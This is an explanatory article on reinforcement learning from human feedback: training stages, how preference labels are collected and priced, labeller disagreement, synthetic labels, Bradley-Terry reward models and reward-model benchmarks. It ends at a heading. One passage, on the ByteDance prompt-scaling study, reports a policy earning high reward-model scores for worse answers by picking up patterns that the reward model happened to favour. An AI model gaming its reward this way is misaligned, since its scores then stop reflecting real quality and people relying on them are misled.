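# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a stage of frontier model training, compared with data quality and scale

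## The training stages of a frontier model and where human feedback fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers from the model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method reached a wide public in late 2022 with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, and developers of chat models still use it or a similar method.

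It comes late in a long process. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts out as a predictor of text, and developers turn it into a product through a series of further stages, most of which they group under the name post-training. How much of the recent progress comes from human feedback, and how much from larger models and better data, is hard to settle, partly because the stages overlap and partly because the leading companies publish few details. The usual sequence looks like this:

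| Stage | What goes in | What the model learns from | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of general text and code | The next token | A base model, fluent and knowledgeable |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mixture: code repositories, long documents, worked reasoning | The next token | A base model ready for the later stages |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers from people or other models | The next token of each example | A model that answers when asked |
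| RLHF | Prompts, plus a reward model trained on human comparisons | A learned score for the whole answer | A model whose answers people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Tasks with checkable results | A program's verdict | A model better at mathematics, code and long tasks |

### Raw text and the meaning of scale

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on several open models, defines a language model in *Lecture 1* of his course as a model that assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by repeatedly drawing the next token from these probabilities. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that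 actually came next. This stage can be much larger than the others because the text already contains the correct next tokens, so nobody has to label it.

The usual measure of success is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", do the same for the other words, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average:

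$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.01 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average is 3.07, which is about as uncertain as choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 would lower the average to 2.61. Real measurements average over a large body of text that the model has not seen. A lower average means the model predicts text better, but it doesn't measure success at any task.

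Scale means some combination of parameters, training tokens and compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. Compute is the amount of arithmetic training takes. It grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training tokens. An influential 2022 analysis estimated the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Production systems now use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

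Data quality is harder to measure. It covers how accurate, varied and relevant the text is, and it has no unit. Developers mostly find out whether a data mixture is good by training on it, and even that can mislead. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) compared mixtures at the chip company NVIDIA and found that the base model's scores did not reliably track results after post-training. They judged each mixture by a short, fixed SFT run instead.

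Mid-training is the most recently named training stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) places it between pretraining and post-training in both compute and data, and says the term reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long inputs as typical aims. The NVIDIA recipe trains on hundreds of billions of tokens from code repositories, proposed code changes, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of agentic traces, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. Each training sequence is 256,000 tokens long.

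As a result, "base model" no longer means quite what it did. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (December 2026) thought it unclear whether any base model still exists with only minimal chain-of-thought ability, the ability to write out reasoning before an answer. Mid-training data already contains such reasoning. A comparison between a recent base model and its finished version therefore starts with a model that has already been trained on more than raw text.

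### Why predicting text does not give an assistant

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through SFT and RLHF. One of the published samples used the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 replied with more prompts, to explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old, the big bang, and evolution. InstructGPT began to tell the story of people going to the moon.

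GPT-3's reply is reasonable, because a line like that could easily appear in a list of exercises, and the model continued the list. Base models can do this even when they have the knowledge to answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that has had post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

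*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways in which the training objective, the likelihood of human text, differs from quality. The training loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to all the human text it is trained on, including bad writing. Finally, the model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, so it ends up working from passages unlike those it learned from.

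SFT deals with part of this. It keeps the next-token objective but changes the examples to questions followed by good answers. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. Modern sets can be vastly larger. The first SFT phase described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model, used 204,800 sequences of 294,912 tokens, or about 60 billion tokens. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as mostly drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has. After SFT, the model answers questions when asked. But it is still trained to imitate, so the weaknesses that Stiennon and colleagues listed remain, and a person or a model has to write every example.

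### Judging, demonstrating and specifying

People can recognise many things that they cannot do, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* around that fact. Their most famous case is a simulated one-legged robot doing a backflip. Nobody can demonstrate the movement with the robot's body, and defining a good backflip in writing is fiddly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints a hand-written reward function, which multiplies backward rotation by a sum that includes height, joint effort and backward motion, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. It took two hours to write and produced an ungainly flip. A person who repeatedly picked the better of two short clips got a more elegant flip from about 900 choices, in under an hour.

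Christiano and colleagues found that comparing pairs of outputs was easier for people than scoring them in some settings, and just as useful for learning what they prefer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had trouble getting consistent fine-grained scores from people. Choosing is easier than scoring or writing, but still difficult. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four short texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

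The same argument applies to prose. Few people can write a good summary on demand, and nobody has a formula for one, but most readers can tell which of two is better. Stiennon and colleagues took a model of 6.7 billion parameters through the stages that existed in 2020, and its summaries of one Reddit post show what each stage did. The poster, a 20-year-old with two jobs, forgot to give one boss the schedule from the other and so got no shifts that week. The base model, prompted with sample summaries, wrote "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do." A labeller gave this accurate but nearly empty summary 2 out of 7. The SFT version included the forgotten schedule but wrongly said that the poster had shifts in "the wrong week", and got 3. The RLHF version described the missing shifts correctly and kept the question of how to make amends. It got 5, while a human-written summary got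 6.

One post is weak evidence, and the gap varies widely between posts. On another post, about a boyfriend and a video game, the base model scored 6 and both later versions scored 7. Across the whole evaluation, labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the RLHF model's summaries and 20% of the SFT model's.

### Policy, reward and rollout

The last stages in the table use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The *policy* is whatever produces the behaviour, in this case the language model, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the score. A *rollout* is one complete attempt. For a chat question, that is a single answer, but a coding agent's rollout can be very long. Microsoft's AI division reported a median of 93 minutes for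 software engineering tasks in one production run (cited in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

In RLHF the reward comes from a *reward model*, which learns from *preference pairs*: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

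The second term is the *KL penalty*. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgments. It was trained on certain kinds of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like them.

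Unlike supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF trains the model on its own answers and scores each answer as a whole. An SFT example gives the model one answer to copy, token by token, whereas a reward can also mark an answer as one to avoid.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having contractors compare clips one or two seconds long. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. Ziegler and colleagues moved to text in 2019 with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a passage, but summarisation models trained on 60,000 mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and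 supervised their labellers much more closely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from single tasks to nearly any task. They trained GPT-3 on requests that customers had typed into it, with 40 contractors writing and ranking answers, and labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT even to a far larger GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its developers in January 2022. It released ChatGPT that November, and for a few months afterwards people used "RLHF" and "post-training" almost interchangeably.

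### How the recipe changed

InstructGPT was trained in three steps that most people copied for about two years: supervised fine-tuning on 13,000 prompts, training a reward model on human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. OpenAI argued at the time that this process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new.

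By 2024, developers of leading models were repeating the feedback loop many times, each time collecting new judgements of the latest version's answers and updating the model. The best-documented recipe of that year is Tülu 3. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks it down into roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and then a short run on 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Tülu team coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for that last stage, which looked like a minor addition.

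A few months later, RLVR was the main stage of post-training for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek ran RLVR on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving, then did a large round of SFT on the model's own best answers. Only the final stage used human feedback, combining reward models for human preference with checkable problems. In 2026 several developers divided the work further by training separate specialists and merging them into one model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes an alignment specialist that learns mainly through RLHF and is one of several teachers.

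Developers have not settled on a single order for the training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, puts preference tuning before reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) puts RLHF last, after reinforcement learning in many task environments at once. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with no RLHF stage. Its developers could check every training prompt with a program, so they saw no reason to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

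### RLHF and the other kinds of reinforcement learning

These methods differ in the source of the reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human judgements. In RLVR, it comes from a program that runs the tests or compares the number. With AI feedback, a model judges instead of a person, usually using written principles or a rubric, which is a list of points to look for. All three methods can use the same optimiser, which is one reason people confuse their names.

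The confusion matters most in discussions of compute. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, takes more than half of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. The large runs Lambert describes train agents across about a million task environments, and most of that work doesn't involve learning what people prefer, so the estimate doesn't show a boom in human feedback. OpenAI's old argument, which relied on post-training's small share of compute, plainly no longer holds for post-training as a whole, though it may still hold for the human-feedback part.

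A model can also be trained on preferences without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the model to preference pairs with no separate reward model and no rollouts. Many people count it as RLHF, although strictly it is not reinforcement learning.

Some RLHF stages rely heavily on model feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, has a stage named RLHF, but nobody collected new human labels for it. A ready-made open reward model scores every answer, and although one of the datasets comes with human preference labels, the training run uses only its prompts. Any human judgement entered earlier, when someone else trained the reward model. NVIDIA's developers did collect new preference data for their alignment teacher, but during training a judge model compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 and averages its scores over a rubric.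 Both count as RLHF in the broad sense because the reward is a learned stand-in for preference, but the name does not specify how much of the reward still comes from people.

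## Collecting human preferences

In the first RLHF systems, people supplied every preference label. OpenAI described the labeling in some detail for InstructGPT (2022), as did Meta for Llama 2 (2023), an open chat model. Few later projects have disclosed as much.

### From prompts to labels

Collecting preferences starts with choosing prompts, which determine what kinds of request the reward model learns about. OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told customers that OpenAI might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out prompts with personal information. Customers wrote about 26,600 of the 33,000 prompts used for the reward model, and labellers wrote the rest. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and about 96% of the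 whole collection was in English. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had its annotators write the prompts, starting with easy ones and moving to harder ones as the model improved.

The current model then answers each prompt more than once. Meta drew two answers from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, so that the answers would differ. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers gives 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the training data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Lambert points out that a label can still teach the model something when both answers in the pair are wrong.

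Labellers follow written instructions that define "better". For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked them to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave guidance on specific cases. For example, "football" shouldn't automatically mean American football, and a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the premise. When the three aims conflicted, OpenAI had labellers put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each.

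OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Researchers first tested candidates by comparing the candidates' rankings and flags on sensitive text with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and by grading the candidates' written answers to delicate prompts. Those who passed received training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

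Most projects then ask for comparisons because, as Ziegler and colleagues found, grades are hard to keep consistent. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) reports the same problem with a five-point scale. Its annotators couldn't tell where "well tailored" ended and "very well tailored" began, and they agreed more on the final ranking when they made relative choices. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Llama 2's annotators had four options, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Anthropic's 2022 project used an eight-point scale with no midpoint but then discarded most of that detail. It left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference and weighted all the others equally, according to a passage quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' data practices.

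Developers filter workers as well as labels, with mixed results. The vaccine project invited back only the most accurate 8% of its first-round workers. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others and saw no benefit.

### Why old labels lose value

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356. It trained five successive RLHF versions of the model during that time. If Meta had collected all the comparisons at the start, they would have covered only responses from an outdated version of the model.

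Early pairs might compare an answer that addresses the question with one that goes off topic. Once the policy stays on topic, those pairs are of little use, and the reward model has to rank answers that differ in ways nobody has labelled. *Llama 2* warns that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on such answers. In the newsletter Interconnects in 2024, Lambert described an attempt at the company Hugging Face to use one model's preference data for another. The attempt failed, but it involved only a small contract. Old labels don't seem to do harm. Meta kept public datasets of other models' answers in its training mixture and saw no damage from them.

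New labels also get harder to produce. The share of near-ties in Llama 2's data rose sharply over the 14 weeks because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good answers. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the human choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time on near-ties, barely above guessing. So the model probably learned less per comparison from the later labels than from the early ones.

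Buyers of preference labels have to coordinate deliveries with their training schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches mainly to calibrate the instructions and throws much of that data away. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the buyer's training pipeline isn't ready by then, the labels become outdated while the vendor keeps delivering more. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

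### What a comparison costs

Frontier developers don't publish their label budgets, and Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process. In *Interconnects*, Lambert estimated that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1, extrapolating from Llama 2 figures and rumours.

Smaller projects report prices, which vary mainly with how long a careful reader needs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of open reward models, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and finished 2,000 to 3,000 a week. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), crowdworkers were paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and three people judged each pair, which comes to about 90 cents per pair. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback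 on Text Spans* (2025) needed an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately challenging question. At $20 an hour, that is $2.33 per label.

The same project got more data out of those seven minutes by having annotators also mark the passages they liked and disliked. The whole task then took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, evidently because most of the time went into reading. Each disliked passage yielded an extra synthetic pair, so one sitting produced an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one.

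None of these prices is for a doctor's or lawyer's time. Lambert reports only one thing about specialists, which is that buyers have to book mathematical and coding work weeks ahead.

### Error and taste

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured almost the same rate on summaries, where guessing would give 50%. It's tempting to read the missing 27% as carelessness. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently finds it with probability $q$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

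$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $q \approx 0.84$, so we would expect 73% agreement from fairly careful people who each make a mistake about one time in six. But the equation works equally well if nobody makes mistakes and 16% of people prefer the other answer. Collecting more labels per pair doesn't distinguish the two cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeller, and both explanations predict a rise of about that size.

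Some pairs have a clearly correct answer, so labellers can disagree only by mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a person asking who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and a labeller who picks Zuma has made a mistake. At the other extreme, where the choice is a matter of taste, Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Summaries fall in between. The researchers working with Stiennon agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had talked over. The higher agreement after discussion suggests that much of the disagreement comes from details one reader missed, though it may also reflect colleagues giving way to each other.

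A more direct test is to ask one person the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent cases with identical text. They judged that in 25 the annotator had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One of these was a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which scored 87 and then 54. A reader could find such an answer balanced or evasive at different times.

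This is good evidence that a label needn't reflect a settled preference, but it doesn't show how much of ordinary RLHF data is noise. Numerical scores vary more than choices, and someone who scores an answer 87 and later 54 might still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned with value-laden questions, and they accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably sound.

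Cleaning human feedback data can change its content. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this effect may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters for consistency would get a stricter model, possibly without intending to. The study did not test whether the filtering makes a better reward model.

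Annotators can also disagree because they understand the task differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, so retesting each annotator won't reveal the problem, and a majority vote will favour the more common reading.

The finished dataset therefore carries the judgements of one group of people following one company's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than any broader notion of human values. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The labellers were also judging requests that somebody else had written, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

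Ouyang and colleagues tested how far such preferences carry over to other people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. Labellers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But these new labellers came from the same vendors as the others, so this was a rather weak test.

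### Labels from models

AI feedback avoids most of the expense because people write down the standard once instead of applying it thousands of times. In constitutional methods, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses the same list of principles for every comparison. A rubric can also be written for a single question. For example, a doctor might list the points that a good answer to a medical query has to cover.

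Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the value for money of human and synthetic preference labels. They had one model write conversations with two candidate replies, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compare the replies 32 times in shuffled order. The majority vote decided the label. Each synthetic pair cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data, using SFT followed by DPO, and measured how often a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to reference answers.

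Synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness at every budget where both were tested. Its gains came mostly from the first few hundred dollars of data, then levelled off. Human data improved results slowly and became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, where it passed the synthetic peak for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never caught up. The best win rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic. Small amounts of human data even made one model worse, as Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.41 to 0.20 after 230 human-labelled summaries and needed about 6,000 to recover. Mixing the two sources within a fixed budget didn't generally help.

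The comparison depends heavily on the price of human labels, which comes from a 2022 project. At *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s lowest figure of ten cents, the same 10,000 human pairs would have cost $1,000. The human pairs also came from existing public datasets, whereas a large developer would buy fresh labels on its own model's answers. A model judged the outcome, and two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error is more than ten points either way, so these figures show only that the judge is roughly as good as another person. For a small team with an ordinary task, model labels look like the sensible purchase.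 The study is much weaker evidence on whether a frontier laboratory could do without human labelers.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and automatic curation of preference pairs. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process built on that work curated tens of millions more. Curation mattered a great deal, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement. The paper attributes most of the gains to human effort, although people handled only a couple of per cent of the final pool. The largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the human contribution was mostly indirect.

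Another approach is to send people only the comparisons where their labels help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform under different divisions of the labelling between people and a model, then uses the division with the best predicted performance. Its developers tested the reward models directly and used them to pick the best of several answers. They left open whether the advantage holds when the reward models are used to train a policy.

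Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they divide the work today. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, the main uses of human data are now writing prompts and working on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

### Getting more from each label

Some comparisons waste a labeller's time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." teaches the reward model almost nothing, while choosing between "positive" and "Neutral." shows which classification the labeller prefers.

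Their system, built at Google DeepMind, finds useful pairs by measuring the reward model's uncertainty. They attach 100 small networks to it, each starting from different random weights. Where the labels so far have settled a question, the networks make similar predictions; elsewhere they differ. For each prompt $X$ the policy writes 16 answers, and the system asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most:

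$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'} \operatorname{Var}_Z\left[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\right]$$

Here $Z$ selects one of the 100 networks, and $p$ is that network's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $Y$ to $Y'$. After every 64 choices, the system updates both the reward model and the policy, so the next questions are always about the current policy's answers.

Asghari and colleagues tested this on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with 200,000 training prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They also project that with a million choices it would match offline RLHF with a billion, but that projection extends fitted curves well past the data.

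Even the tenfold figure is uncertain, because a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated every choice and also graded the final answers. The simulated choices include random noise, but not the effects of fatigue or changing interpretations of the instructions. The offline baseline also takes all its answers from the starting model, a practice Meta had already stopped in 2023, so the gain over weekly batches should be smaller. To use the method with people, a developer would need labellers available to answer 64 questions at a time between updates, instead of a vendor delivering data weekly.

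Training the policy also uses prompts, which are easy to add because they need no human labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an original one million and got no improvement. The reward model gave about 90% of the new prompts a score above 0.5, meaning that it rated the policy's answer above a strong reference answer. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many with high scores were worse than the reference and had picked up patterns that the reward model happened to score highly.

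So they kept only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusting for subject, and added those to the original million. On their harder test set, this raised the overall score of a model of about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. Also starting the run with coding and mathematics prompts raised it to 35.4. Human graders scored the version with both changes at 67.6, against 64.4 for the baseline. The gain from selection alone is modest, but it came from adding about half a million prompts, whereas adding all five million had brought no gain. On a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. The right fraction presumably depends on the reward model, since a more reliable one would leave fewer prompts on which the policy could earn a high score with a bad answer.

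## Turning preferences into a reward, and how the reward fails

A preference label records a choice between two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer on its own. Developers get from one to the other with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

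$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will go to A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Nobody observes the scores, so training looks for the ones that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ in each of $N$ pairs. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the $N$ individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise:

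$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B and the labeller chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the labeller chose B, it adds 1.31. With a gap of 3 points, the pair adds 0.05 or 3.05, so ranking a pair wrongly by a wide margin adds far more than ranking it wrongly by a narrow one. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect training.

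The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. The added number can also vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a 2 on another. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that developers have to fix the zero point by convention or use the scores only for ranking.

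The model also assumes that people's choices fit a consistent set of scores. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A has to beat C 88% of the time. People's choices don't have to follow this pattern. A single score also can't represent disagreement among raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analyses a dataset of repeated ratings in which 24% of answers received both low and high marks for helpfulness, and a single score for such an answer falls somewhere between those marks.

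### Inside a reward model

To build a standard reward model, the developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with a "head" that outputs one number. The network converts the prompt and answer into a list of values (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the head multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. In practice, training adjusts the whole network. If it changed only the head's weights, it would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for two answers.

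A reward model's performance depends a good deal on the model it starts from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from many different starting models. In mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat even the 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama.

Developers usually train a reward model for only one pass over the comparisons, because it overfits easily. That limit seems too strict. Malik and colleagues listed their best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data, and eight of those had trained for two passes.

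### Measuring accuracy

To test a reward model, researchers collect prompts for which they know the better answer and count how often the model ranks it first. The original RewardBench used pairs, so guessing scored 50%. RewardBench 2 uses one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the guessing score to 25%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. One part tests ties, where a prompt has several equally correct answers. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers, and the reward model should score them all about equally and above any wrong one. Leading reward models scored 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

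The best reward model on *RewardBench 2* in 2025 was an eight-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which scored 84.1. It got 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers and 96.7 for safety, but only 66.3 for checking precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for a judge with a library of rubrics and tools, and 86.0 when the judge also had material specific to each question. The closed models in its comparison, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the best current judges may well do better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page still lists the test as unsaturated. Newer tests extend the method to long documents and to individual users' preferences, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

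A reward model's benchmark score is a better guide to how well it picks answers than to how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores, at 0.87. They also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm. Reward models that matched the policy's origins and training prompts led to similar results, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models that came from a different line of models than the policy did much worse, including some with top scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* gives a small example, in which the reward model ArmoRM beat another, FsfairX, by 66.5 to 62.9 on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with ArmoRM scored lower on a conversation test, at 71.5 against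 73.6.

### Graders that write, check or compare

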